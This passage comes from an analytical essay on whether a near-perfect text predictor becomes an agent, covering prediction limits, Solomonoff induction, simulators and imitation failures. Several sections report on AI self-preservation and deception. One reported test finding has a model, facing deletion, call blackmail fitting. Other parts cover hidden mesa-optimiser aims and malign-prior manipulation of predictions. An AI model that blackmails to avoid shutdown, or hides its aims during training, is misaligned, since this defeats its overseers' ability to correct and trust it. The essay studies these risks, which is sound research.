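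Demski presents both closures as something that later training methods might approach, and doesn't claim that prediction alone would reach either. He thinks pure pretraining is limited to whatever people can produce a lot of data for. He also reports that when he asked models to prove new theorems, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. That evidence is now dated. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though reinforcement learning may partly explain that result.

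Both closures include conclusions regardless of how much work it takes to reach them. For example, the prime factors of every RSA number follow from school arithmetic, so they belong to the deductive closure, however hard they are to find.

### Learning what no document states

Experimental evidence suggests that training on prediction can give a model knowledge that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 short documents, each giving the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, so no single distance revealed much about its location. When later asked what City 50337 was, without seeing the documents or reasoning in writing, the models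 named the right city 56% of the time on average. The models could also use this knowledge to pick the local food from a list whose other items came from neighbouring countries, giving the right dish a probability of 57%.

In another task, the models saw only individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Being 90% confident whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a trained model had seen from the probabilities it gave to the two answers in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write out its definition, although they struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

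This supports janus's view of what a predictor can learn, but it supports step 2 less strongly. The researchers started from chat models, which were already trained to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model would state what it had inferred. They also created the training documents for the experiment, and ordinary text is much messier. In four of the five tasks, each hidden fact had a consistent label. In the fifth, which had no such labels, GPT-3.5 scored above the baseline but still did poorly.

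*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) later suggested a modest explanation for many of these results. In many cases, the extra training had essentially added one fixed vector to the network's internal activity, which pushed the model towards a general concept whatever the input was. Adding such a vector directly had the same effect. If this is how a model learns that City 50337 is Paris, it has matched the evidence to a concept it already had. That is real induction, but easier than forming a concept nobody has had before, which the more ambitious versions of the inductive closure would need.

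### Playing better than the players

A model can also outperform the people it learned from without discovering anything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study when this happens. In their basic setting, k experts all respond to the same kinds of input, and the training text contains equal amounts from each. The best predictor f̂ then reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. If R(f) is the average quality of the responses that f gives, it follows that

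R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

because an average can't exceed its largest member. So in this setting a perfect predictor never beats the best expert.

The result depends on how a program draws responses from the model. At temperature 1, it samples them with exactly the probabilities the model gives. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely response, and at zero the program always picks it. Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise blunders at random. The program plays the best move 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature zero. Choosing the most likely response is in effect a vote among the players, so it doesn't help when they share a mistake. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the program at temperature zero always falls into it too.

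Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the website Lichess. They trained models to predict the text of games, without giving them the rules or showing them the board, and left out all players above a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players, probably because stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves fewer individual errors for a vote to cancel. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the lower temperature avoided a serious blunder. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence that the models found solutions a human expert couldn't have found.

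Sampling at low temperature also departs from prediction. People blunder, so a program that never does is a worse predictor of people. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about 20% of the facts and wrong, in different ways, about the others. A model trained on the experts' writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only about 20% at temperature 1, where an accurate predictor should be right as often as the experts are.

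At temperature 1, a perfect predictor can beat every individual author only if we drop the assumption that all experts write equally about everything, as Abreu and colleagues do. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, a doctor has the opposite record, and each writes 80% of the answers in their own field. A perfect predictor of these answers is right 78% of the time in both fields (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), while the lawyer and the doctor each average 60% across the two. This is a large part of why a chatbot can seem to know more than anybody. But the predictor is still worse than the lawyer on legal questions.

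### Questions nobody had answered yet

Predicting text from one period is a poor guide to what people discover in the next, and several groups have begun to measure this with models trained only on old writing. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, then measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), using 2,344 events, reports a similar rise for other historical models around their own cutoff dates.

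A perfect predictor of text from 1930 would answer questions about the future as people writing in 1930 did. If most of them dismissed the idea of another world war, most of its answers would too, even if the newspapers of the day, read together, contained evidence that one was likely.

Scientific discovery is a harder test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody has come close to building one that does. 张 describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900 and then gave observations that had puzzled physicists of the time. It once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the light quantum, but it mostly produced plausible phrases in the style of the period. These models are small and their prediction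 error is far above the minimum, so their failures reveal little about a perfect predictor. Their occasional successes are also hard to interpret, because later text leaks into the training data. For example, the model that Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931 can reproduce some details of the Second World War.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the obstacle is fundamental. Deduction can't supply new premises, and induction needs many observations, but Einstein had few. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction (proposing a new hypothesis to explain what one has seen) and that language models are structurally incapable of it. If Zahavy is right, general relativity lay outside both closures of what was known in 1911.

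The argument is strong against a model that only extends frequent patterns but weaker against an ideal predictor. An ideal predictor that weighed every hypothesis it could state, favouring simple ones, would have considered general relativity from the start, and even a few observations would have changed the probability it gave the theory. But it would also have considered many rival theories, and with so little data it might have put most of its confidence in the wrong ones. So the ideal predictor's problem is again that the evidence is too limited to settle which theory is right. Whether any trainable network could search through so many hypotheses is a separate question, and one episode in the history of physics is weak evidence about it.

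### Asking through an invented document

If a model's answer depends on the kind of document it is continuing, a user might get better answers by inventing a document likely to contain them. Hubinger and colleagues work out this strategy in detail. They compare a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which text reaches the training set. The model treats a prompt as text that has already appeared in front of this camera and continues with what would most probably come next. For example, a user could write the opening of an alignment textbook dated 2050 and hope the model writes the rest.

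If a prompt opens like a textbook from 2050, a good predictor will continue it according to where such a text is likely to have come from. Suppose that a collection of a billion documents contains 100 stories, jokes and experiments with prompts that open this way. Suppose also that the predictor assigns a probability of one in a trillion to any given document coming from the future, and that one in a thousand documents from the future would open this way. The expected number of genuine textbooks in the collection is then one millionth, against 100 imitations, so the odds are a hundred million to one that the text is an imitation. The predictor will therefore continue it as an imitation, and a better predictor will do so more reliably.

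Hubinger and colleagues found hints of this in an early GPT-3.5 model. It often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But its judgments were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it missed obvious clues, such as a report of midterm elections in a year without any. The researchers are therefore only weakly confident that the model treats text about the future as fiction.

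They suggest several remedies. A user can add evidence, such as news reports about the textbook or statements of support that named researchers have signed cryptographically. News reports are of limited use, because a novelist can invent them as easily as the textbook. A valid signature is much stronger evidence because it can't be forged, but that also prevents the user from making one up, and honest researchers won't sign for a solution they haven't seen. Changing the training is more promising. If developers label every training document truthfully with its date and web address, the model learns to trust the labels, and a user can later supply a false one. Developers can also present documents in date order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text.

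Even a prompt that the model takes as genuine doesn't make it an oracle. A user can specify only what a document looks like, so the model predicts, for example, a textbook that *claims* to solve the problem, and some such textbooks will be wrong. When Hubinger and colleagues changed the title in their prompt to look like that of a technical report from a known research group, the model announced a full solution and then offered more generalities. An improbable premise can also lead a model to an improbable explanation, such as that a hostile AI wrote the text.

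Reaching the entropy floor also guarantees nothing about how a model handles kinds of documents that never occur. The loss is an average over real text, so it is unaffected by what the model does with a prompt that has no chance of appearing there. The model's response to such a prompt depends on how it generalises. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a model trained on full written reasoning can fit its training examples through a shortcut that relies on irrelevant parts of the context. The shortcut fails when those parts change, even though the model could have represented the correct rule.

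### Which answers would be correct

A perfect predictor would answer a question correctly when the question and its context settle the answer and the kind of document it is continuing gives that answer reliably. Most questions about what is in reference books meet both conditions, as do new exercises of the kind found in textbooks with answer keys.

It also covers some questions that no person can answer. People who build a problem backwards from its solution, as with the list of products and their factors, record correct answers to problems they couldn't have solved. Someone who had intercepted an enciphered message could add it to a list of ciphertexts, each followed by its plain text. The two always match in genuine lists, so a predictor with the lowest possible loss would decipher the message if it treated the new entry as genuine. It could also solve any other problem that is easy to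 set and hard to solve, if such lists are part of the text it predicts.

Forecasts fall in between. Given the methods section of a new experiment, a perfect predictor would give calibrated probabilities for the results a paper would report. If journals mostly print successes, those probabilities would overstate the chance that the treatment works.

The remedy for the other questions depends on why prediction fails. If the text leaves several causes open, someone has to make new observations. If the model has the knowledge but the text's likely author doesn't, people need a way to get it from the model other than through predicted text. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second case with a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, a perfect forecast of the camera's image still shows a diamond. To learn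 about the theft, one would have to read the model's internal representation of the room, and nobody has a reliable general method for that.

When an answer is easier to check than to find, people can sample many continuations and keep the ones that pass the check. If a model writes a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts on average, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a proof checker will identify it. Reinforcement learning builds this kind of selection into training. Both methods favour true answers over likely ones by using a check that is not part of the prediction objective.

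## Whether a predictor that models agents is itself an agent

Step 3 of the argument is that a system able to solve deliberation problems is, or contains, an agent. A predictor of human writing has many agents to model, such as lawyers, generals and chess players, who choose their words and moves for their expected consequences. But predicting something doesn't generally require sharing its properties, as when an astronomer predicts a comet's orbit, so Step 3 needs a further argument that a system that predicts agents becomes one. For an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, the question has a fairly clear answer, because mathematicians have defined both the predictor and the agent that can be built from it. Neural networks are harder to judge because nobody can determine what a network contains from its training objective alone.

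### An ideal predictor and an ideal agent

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where a sequence comes from. The programs are strings of bits that run on some fixed general-purpose machine. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

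M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that print x first.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the mixture gives a probability of 16/17 that the next bit is 0.

This method's loss is extremely close to the entropy floor. If some program of K bits computes the true probabilities of a text, the mixture's total loss exceeds the floor by at most about K bits, however long the text is. If ten million bits, a little over a megabyte, were enough to describe the process that produces human writing, the average excess over a trillion tokens would be at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. That is well below the 0.0002 nats needed to guarantee that no test can easily tell a hundred-token continuation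 from a real one.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no procedure can compute the weights exactly. The weights also depend on which machine runs the programs. People usually answer that mixtures for different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these answers are in tension. Still, as a definition of near-perfect prediction, the mixture is the best available test case for step 3.

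To get an agent, one has to add something. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combines the mixture with decision theory to define an agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It chooses its next action by

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions a₁ … aₘ with the percepts e₁ … eₘ. That sum is Solomonoff's mixture again, except that its predictions now depend on what AIXI does. Everything to the left of it is new. The rewards say which futures are better, and the alternating maxima and sums search through possible actions and average over the environment's possible responses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly describes the mixture as the "world model" that AIXI uses for planning,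 and Hutter's later *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls prediction without the additions "passive".

The mixture alone doesn't favour any outcome. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of meeting a tiger if the left door is opened and a 30% chance if the right door is opened. An AIXI agent that maximises reward for staying alive opens the right door. Replacing "max" with "min" throughout the formula gives an agent that opens the left door, using the same predictions. So in this ideal case, near-perfect prediction doesn't make a system an agent or determine the goal of an agent built from the predictor.

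### Agents among the hypotheses

Step 3 also allows that the predictor might only *contain* an agent. Some programs in the mixture simulate people, since that is one way to predict what people write. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that other programs contain unintended agents that might deliberately corrupt the mixture's predictions.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. A program could do this by simulating the person, the Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The prior weights programs by their length and ignores how long they take to run, so simulating a universe counts as a simple hypothesis if its laws and starting conditions can be stated briefly. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes might be enough to specify a universe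 that produces intelligent life and a rule for reading bits out of it, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The inhabitants of such a universe could discover that their physics is very simple. They could infer that the program they live in has some weight in the predictions of any civilisation elsewhere that uses Solomonoff induction. They might then make their universe output whatever such a civilisation is observing, predict accurately for years, and distort one prediction when the civilisation faces a decision that matters to the inhabitants.

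An honest program doesn't automatically outweigh the deceptive one. If it predicts a camera's recordings by simulating our universe, it also has to specify where the camera is and how to read it, which takes many bits. The deceptive program's inhabitants can write their output to places in their universe that take few bits to specify. The deception itself takes no extra bits, because the inhabitants come up with it. If the deceptive program and the best honest one differ in length by 10 bits, the shorter has about a thousand times the weight of the longer, and this ratio stays the same as long as both predict equally well. The argument therefore depends on how their lengths compare, which nobody can calculate.

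Christiano later retold the argument as a story in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation decides at random whether to attempt the manipulation, with a 1% chance that it does, which would reduce its weight by only about 7 bits. His critic objected that the inhabitants can't observe the rule that turns events in their world into output. If the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing, there are more than 10³⁸ possible rules, and studying physics wouldn't help the inhabitants choose among them. Christiano replied that they could write to many likely places at once, and would only have to be easier to read than an ordinary camera, whose makers weren't trying to be read from outside their universe.

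The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't simulate a world where someone uses it, but at most one where someone uses a practical approximation. A practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe to predict one camera is very slow. A commenter answered that a manipulator only needs to understand the predictor well enough to influence it, much as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust. Nostalgebraist accepts that this might be possible but says that presentations of the malign prior argument never show that it is.

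The limit on total loss doesn't settle the matter either. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one reader used that limit to defend a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. Another pointed out that a program with a goal could delay a false prediction for any length of time. Giving a probability of 1/1000 to what actually happens adds only 10 bits to the loss, so a limit of several million bits allows many such errors.

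Wyeth had been sceptical but came to think that the argument exploits a real flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume, as people do, that anything making predictions about the world is part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar observation about AIXI, which exists outside its environment and is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff". The mixture doesn't favour data from a decision-maker's camera over data from the inside of a star, so specifying the camera takes extra bits. Manipulators avoid many of those bits because they are interested only in decision-makers. However, Wyeth lists many conditions that the manipulators' universe would have to meet. For example, it would have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants would have to care about other universes. He guesses that the mixture probably isn't corrupted in practice.

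Even if Christiano is right, the mixture as a whole has no goal. It averages over its programs, and an agent inside one of them can influence the result only by predicting worse than it could. At the entropy floor the agent can't do this, since the probabilities match the true frequencies on every kind of text that occurs. Slightly above the floor it can do so occasionally, because the average loss can stay low despite rare errors. So in the ideal case a predictor may contain an agent, but good prediction doesn't require that agent to have any influence.

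### The characters and the model

A neural network is far too small to simulate universes, so an agent inside it would have to arise in some other way. The most obvious candidates are the people whose writing the network predicts. Janus's essay *Simulators* (2022) compares a language model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the objects those laws govern. The same laws apply to a guided missile and to the aircraft trying to escape it, without having the goal of either. Similarly, one model can write the lines of a detective who wants to solve a murder and of the murderer who wants to get away with it.

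On this view, a goal belongs to a simulated character and lasts only while the text continues to involve that character. The blog post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* identifies two differences between a simulator and an agent in the usual sense. A simulator doesn't act directly on the world it represents, and it has no stable core, such as a fixed set of preferences, that would predict its behaviour in every setting.

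*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains how training a network to predict text could lead it to model agents. People write with beliefs and aims that a model never observes. A model that infers them from the first part of a document can predict the rest better, so training favours networks that make the inference. Andreas claims that current models sometimes do this approximately, and that these inferences influence what they write.

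Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no labels showing who wrote them. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

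That is about as good as any guesser could do if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets has a one in sixteen chance of drawing the first five statements all from the same set. Only these articles, about 2% of the total, would mislead an ideal guesser.

Andreas also checked that the network used this information. When he set its internal state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that kind of author. Yet he says the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

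Results from real text are less clear. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. But a reviewer's attitude is much simpler than a plan. Andreas also reports results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions as well as to predict text. It could distinguish what a physicist would expect of a leaf dropped in a vacuum from what a novice would expect, but it also contradicted itself, writing that someone first ate grilled cheese after her mother's death and that her mother always made it for her.

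These results support janus's distinction between a model and its characters, but they don't show that the characters are harmless or unreal. If a model simulates a chess player well enough, the moves will win games against real opponents. But we can't infer the model's goal from the character's, because training also rewards the model for reproducing the player's blunders, just as it rewards reproducing the mistakes of the pupil who forgets to carry.

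### When planning is the easiest way to predict

The main opposing view is that a model can't predict many different agents well without acquiring a planner of its own. Suppose a model has to predict what people with 1,000 goals would do in each of 1,000 situations. It could store a million separate answers, or it could learn one procedure that takes a goal and a situation and works out what to do. The procedure takes less space and also works for combinations that never appeared in training.

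In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue with habryka, the pseudonymous writer dxu argues that something comes to represent a goal when the desired outcome is easier to specify than the steps that lead to it. To reach a house on a straight road, a driver only needs to be told to keep going. But in a city with 20 junctions, any of which might be closed, there are about a million combinations of open and closed junctions, and it is much easier to give the driver the address and a map than to write a route for each. Dxu points out that a player doesn't need search in tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. In more complex settings, dxu expects search to beat such rules unless it takes too much computation.

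Habryka doubted that this applies to language models, because most kinds of search repeat the same operation many times, while a forward pass has a fixed number of steps, and because training mostly improves next-token prediction. Dxu replied with the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network learns to imitate the results of a search through future moves. In a single pass, that network outputs only probabilities for the next move, but dxu expected its internal computation to look further ahead. Habryka still worried that all of this computation has to fit into one pass, and experiments would have to show how much can.

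Even a powerful planner inside the model wouldn't by itself give the model a goal. If the planner takes its goal from the text, it will plan the detective's actions on one page and the murderer's on the next. To be an agent in the sense needed for step 3, the model would have to apply the planner to its own outputs, to pursue a goal that persists when the text changes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, describes how training could produce a network with its own objective. Training is a search through possible networks for one that scores well. That network might itself carry out a search, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective might differ from the training objective. For instance, a network that aimed to remain in use might predict text accurately because developers discard poor predictors. Its outputs during training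 would then be the same as those of a network with no such aim, so both would have the same prediction loss.

This shows that the loss doesn't rule out a hidden aim, but not that training is likely to produce one. To predict a token, a network with a hidden aim has to do everything the plain predictor does, and also work out or remember that predicting well serves its aim. This extra work uses some of the network's limited capacity without lowering the loss, which is a reason to expect the plain predictor, though a weak one if the extra work is small. Habryka suspects that machinery developed for predicting tokens could easily be redirected to pursuing a goal over a whole text, but admits having trouble making the argument explicit. On present evidence, it is more plausible that very good prediction requires planning than that it requires a persistent aim.

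### The dispute over a homunculus

In 2023, safety researchers debated whether a language model might contain a "homunculus", a generally capable agent inside the network that predicts text as its job. Sceptics observed that nobody had found one in GPT-4, and that models hadn't come to look more like one as they improved. Others replied that GPT-4 was still far from human-level in the ways that mattered, and that a little agency would help with many prediction problems.

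The defenders of agency gave the example of a document whose author has invented a password, printed its hash and asked for a guess. A person could run a program to search for the password, or pay the author five dollars to reveal it. A language model can't do either, because it has to predict the answer straight after the question, with no way to act first. They took this as a sign that a language model alone would never reach human level. They added that a predictor that could consult a more capable agent before answering would achieve a lower loss.

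They are right about the lower loss, but the example shows that agency helps a predictor when the predictor can act. In pretraining it can't, because the text already exists and the next token is the one the author wrote, whatever probabilities the model outputs. Suppose a model gave extra probability to "The End" in the middle of a difficult novel, to reach some easy blank pages. The novel would continue, and the model would have a higher loss on that token. So pretraining doesn't reward steering a text towards something easier to predict. Any tendency to steer must have arisen as a side effect of something that training does reward.

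The comparison with evolution in Astral Codex Ten is a reason not to conclude too much from this. At the top level, companies looking for a useful product correspond to evolution. At the next level, token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of its sensations. Ordinary thinking is the lowest level. What happens at one level needn't resemble the level above it. For example, a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though his brain evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce.

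If the brain learns by prediction, people are a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on prediction can't have goals. But they are weak evidence that prediction alone produces goals, because evolution also gave them hunger, pain and other drives. A brain that only predicted its sensations could do so very well by staying in a dark, silent room. The comparison with people leaves open whether pretraining supplies anything that plays the role of those drives.

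*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* tries to define actions and goals as kinds of belief. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. For example, if I believe that I am about to pick up a glass of water, I will. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" is not, because it will happen whatever I do. "I will freeze" is not a goal either, because I don't expect it to happen, even though I could bring it about.

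The post applies this to a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that Gemini 3.1 Pro still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases where it identified the scenario as an artificial test. In one scenario, where it faced deletion and had material for blackmail, it wrote that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". According to the post, the model was producing the most coherent continuation rather than pursuing survival.

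That is a plausible reading of the behaviour, but the definition of a goal is too broad to support step 3. Suppose a forecaster announces rain only because rain is likely, but knows the announcement will keep people away from the beach. Under this definition, an empty beach would be one of the forecaster's goals. The post also acknowledges that its definition doesn't yet cover long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. The post attributes the change from simulator to agent largely to later training and to software that turns a model's outputs into actions, and a base model has neither.

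### World models and general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can always see the current state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and responds to each situation with a definite action. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between several such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal of this kind. Then anyone who can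 observe its choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot has a sticky button that works 70% of the time. The robot is told either to go left and then have at most k of its next 100 presses succeed, or to go right and then have more than k succeed. It can't control whether a press succeeds, so it can only choose the likelier outcome. It should go right if k is 50 and left if k is 90. The value of k at which it switches will be close to 70, which reveals the probability it was acting on, even if that number isn't in its code.

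For this button, an agent that performs as well as possible (δ = 0) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals must reveal the probability to within 0.065. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the error can be as large as 0.092. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state needn't know anything about these probabilities. They tested the method in simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. It recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

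*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds in general. For example, an agent that always sees the same thing can succeed at every such goal without knowing anything about the world.

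The theorem shows that a general agent must have a predictive model of its environment, but step 3 requires the converse, that a system with such a model is a general agent. For example, a system could store every transition probability exactly and respond to every goal with the same action. It would have a perfect world model but fail at nearly every goal. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned a world model but perform badly because it plans badly. They also caution that their proof shows only that a model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

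The result suggests that a good predictor might need little added to become an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that with an accurate world model, one can find a good course of action for any well-defined goal without gathering more data. The simplest program for doing so is short. It lists the possible sequences of actions, uses the predictor to estimate what each would lead to, scores the results and picks the best. But ten options at each of 20 steps already make 10²⁰ sequences, so a practical version would need a much better search method. Someone would also have to supply the scoring rule, because even perfect predictions don't determine it.

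## What happens when predictions are used as actions

A predictor that isn't an agent can still do an agent's job if someone carries out whatever it predicts a capable person would do next. In some simple tasks, however, even a perfect predictor of experts would do far worse than the experts when used this way, so better prediction would not help. If it matched them, step 3 would be true for practical purposes, whatever the network contained.

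### Taking one's own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in each box half the time. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model then learns to predict records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

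The best possible predictor of these records gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses. Once the expert has opened box 1, the predictor predicts the prize with certainty, because the prize follows in every such record.

If the model plays in the expert's place, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens each box half the time. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. If the model opens box 1, it therefore assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

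Let θ be the box that holds the prize and a the box opened. A model that treats a like any other fact in its context conditions on it, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′) P(θ′).

For θ = a this is (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1. That is correct for the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The model's choice didn't depend on it, so the choice is no evidence about the prize. The right formula treats the choice as an intervention, an action that comes from outside the process that produced the records:

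P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

If the model can see θ, both formulas give the same prediction of what is in the box, because the choice then reveals nothing new. The delusion occurs only when the expert acted on something the model can't see.

A model's mistaken belief can survive contrary evidence. In another example, Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. That failure should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of their previous value. But an expert would pick machine 3 six times as often if it were the best, and the model treats its own pick as if the expert had made it. The odds therefore double each time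 the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing.

In one of three simulated runs, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, though machine 1 was the best. A second run also settled on a wrong machine, and the third found the best one. When the model treated its own choices as interventions, it tried more machines and came to favour the best one in all three runs.

Every token a language model writes is an action of this kind. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model without enough information to identify a research paper's author, which writes "Maxwell" as a guess. That guess is now part of its context. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

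An agent also has to notice when it lacks information and go and get it. Experts who already know where a prize is never give anything up to get a hint, so a model that acts by perfectly predicting their actions won't either.

Ortega and colleagues note that even an archive containing every possible sequence of events wouldn't fix this problem. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. A recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that can fix the problem. The model acts, an expert who knows θ reveals what they would have done at that point, and the game continues from the model's action.

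The harm from this depends on the task. If the context reveals nearly everything the expert knew, the delusion is negligible. In chess, for instance, both players see the whole board, so a move reveals nothing new about the position, but it does reveal something about the player, which leads to a different fault.

### Playing as if someone else will finish the game

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the second fault with a card game. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Opening with a diamond and later playing a heart always loses.

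Suppose a model learns from the games of players who choose at random. A player who opens with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of playing two more, against a 1/2 chance of winning after a heart. Among the winners, the share who opened with a diamond is

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

To make the model play to win, a user can start the game with a label saying that the player won, and let the model continue. A perfect predictor will then open with a diamond only a third of the time, because only a third of the winning random players did. When it does, it always wins, because every winner who opened with a diamond played two more, and so will the model. It wins half the games it opens with a heart. Overall it wins 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players and 100% for a player who always chooses diamonds.

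Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its first move as if an average player from the data would make the later ones, so it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. The problem gets worse as plans get longer. If winning took ten diamonds instead of three, only one in 512 random players who opened with a diamond would win, and the model would open with a diamond in one game out of 257.

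Random players are an extreme case. If the context shows that an expert is playing, a good predictor expects expert moves later too, and the fault is smaller. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well. But a prompt can help only if the training data include players who complete such plans and the context can show that one of them is playing. General agency requires long plans in unfamiliar domains, where such players are rare.

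### Retraining on the model's own games

Both faults come from a mismatch between the players in the data and the model that replaces them. Douglas and colleagues show that training the model further on its own games can remove the mismatch.

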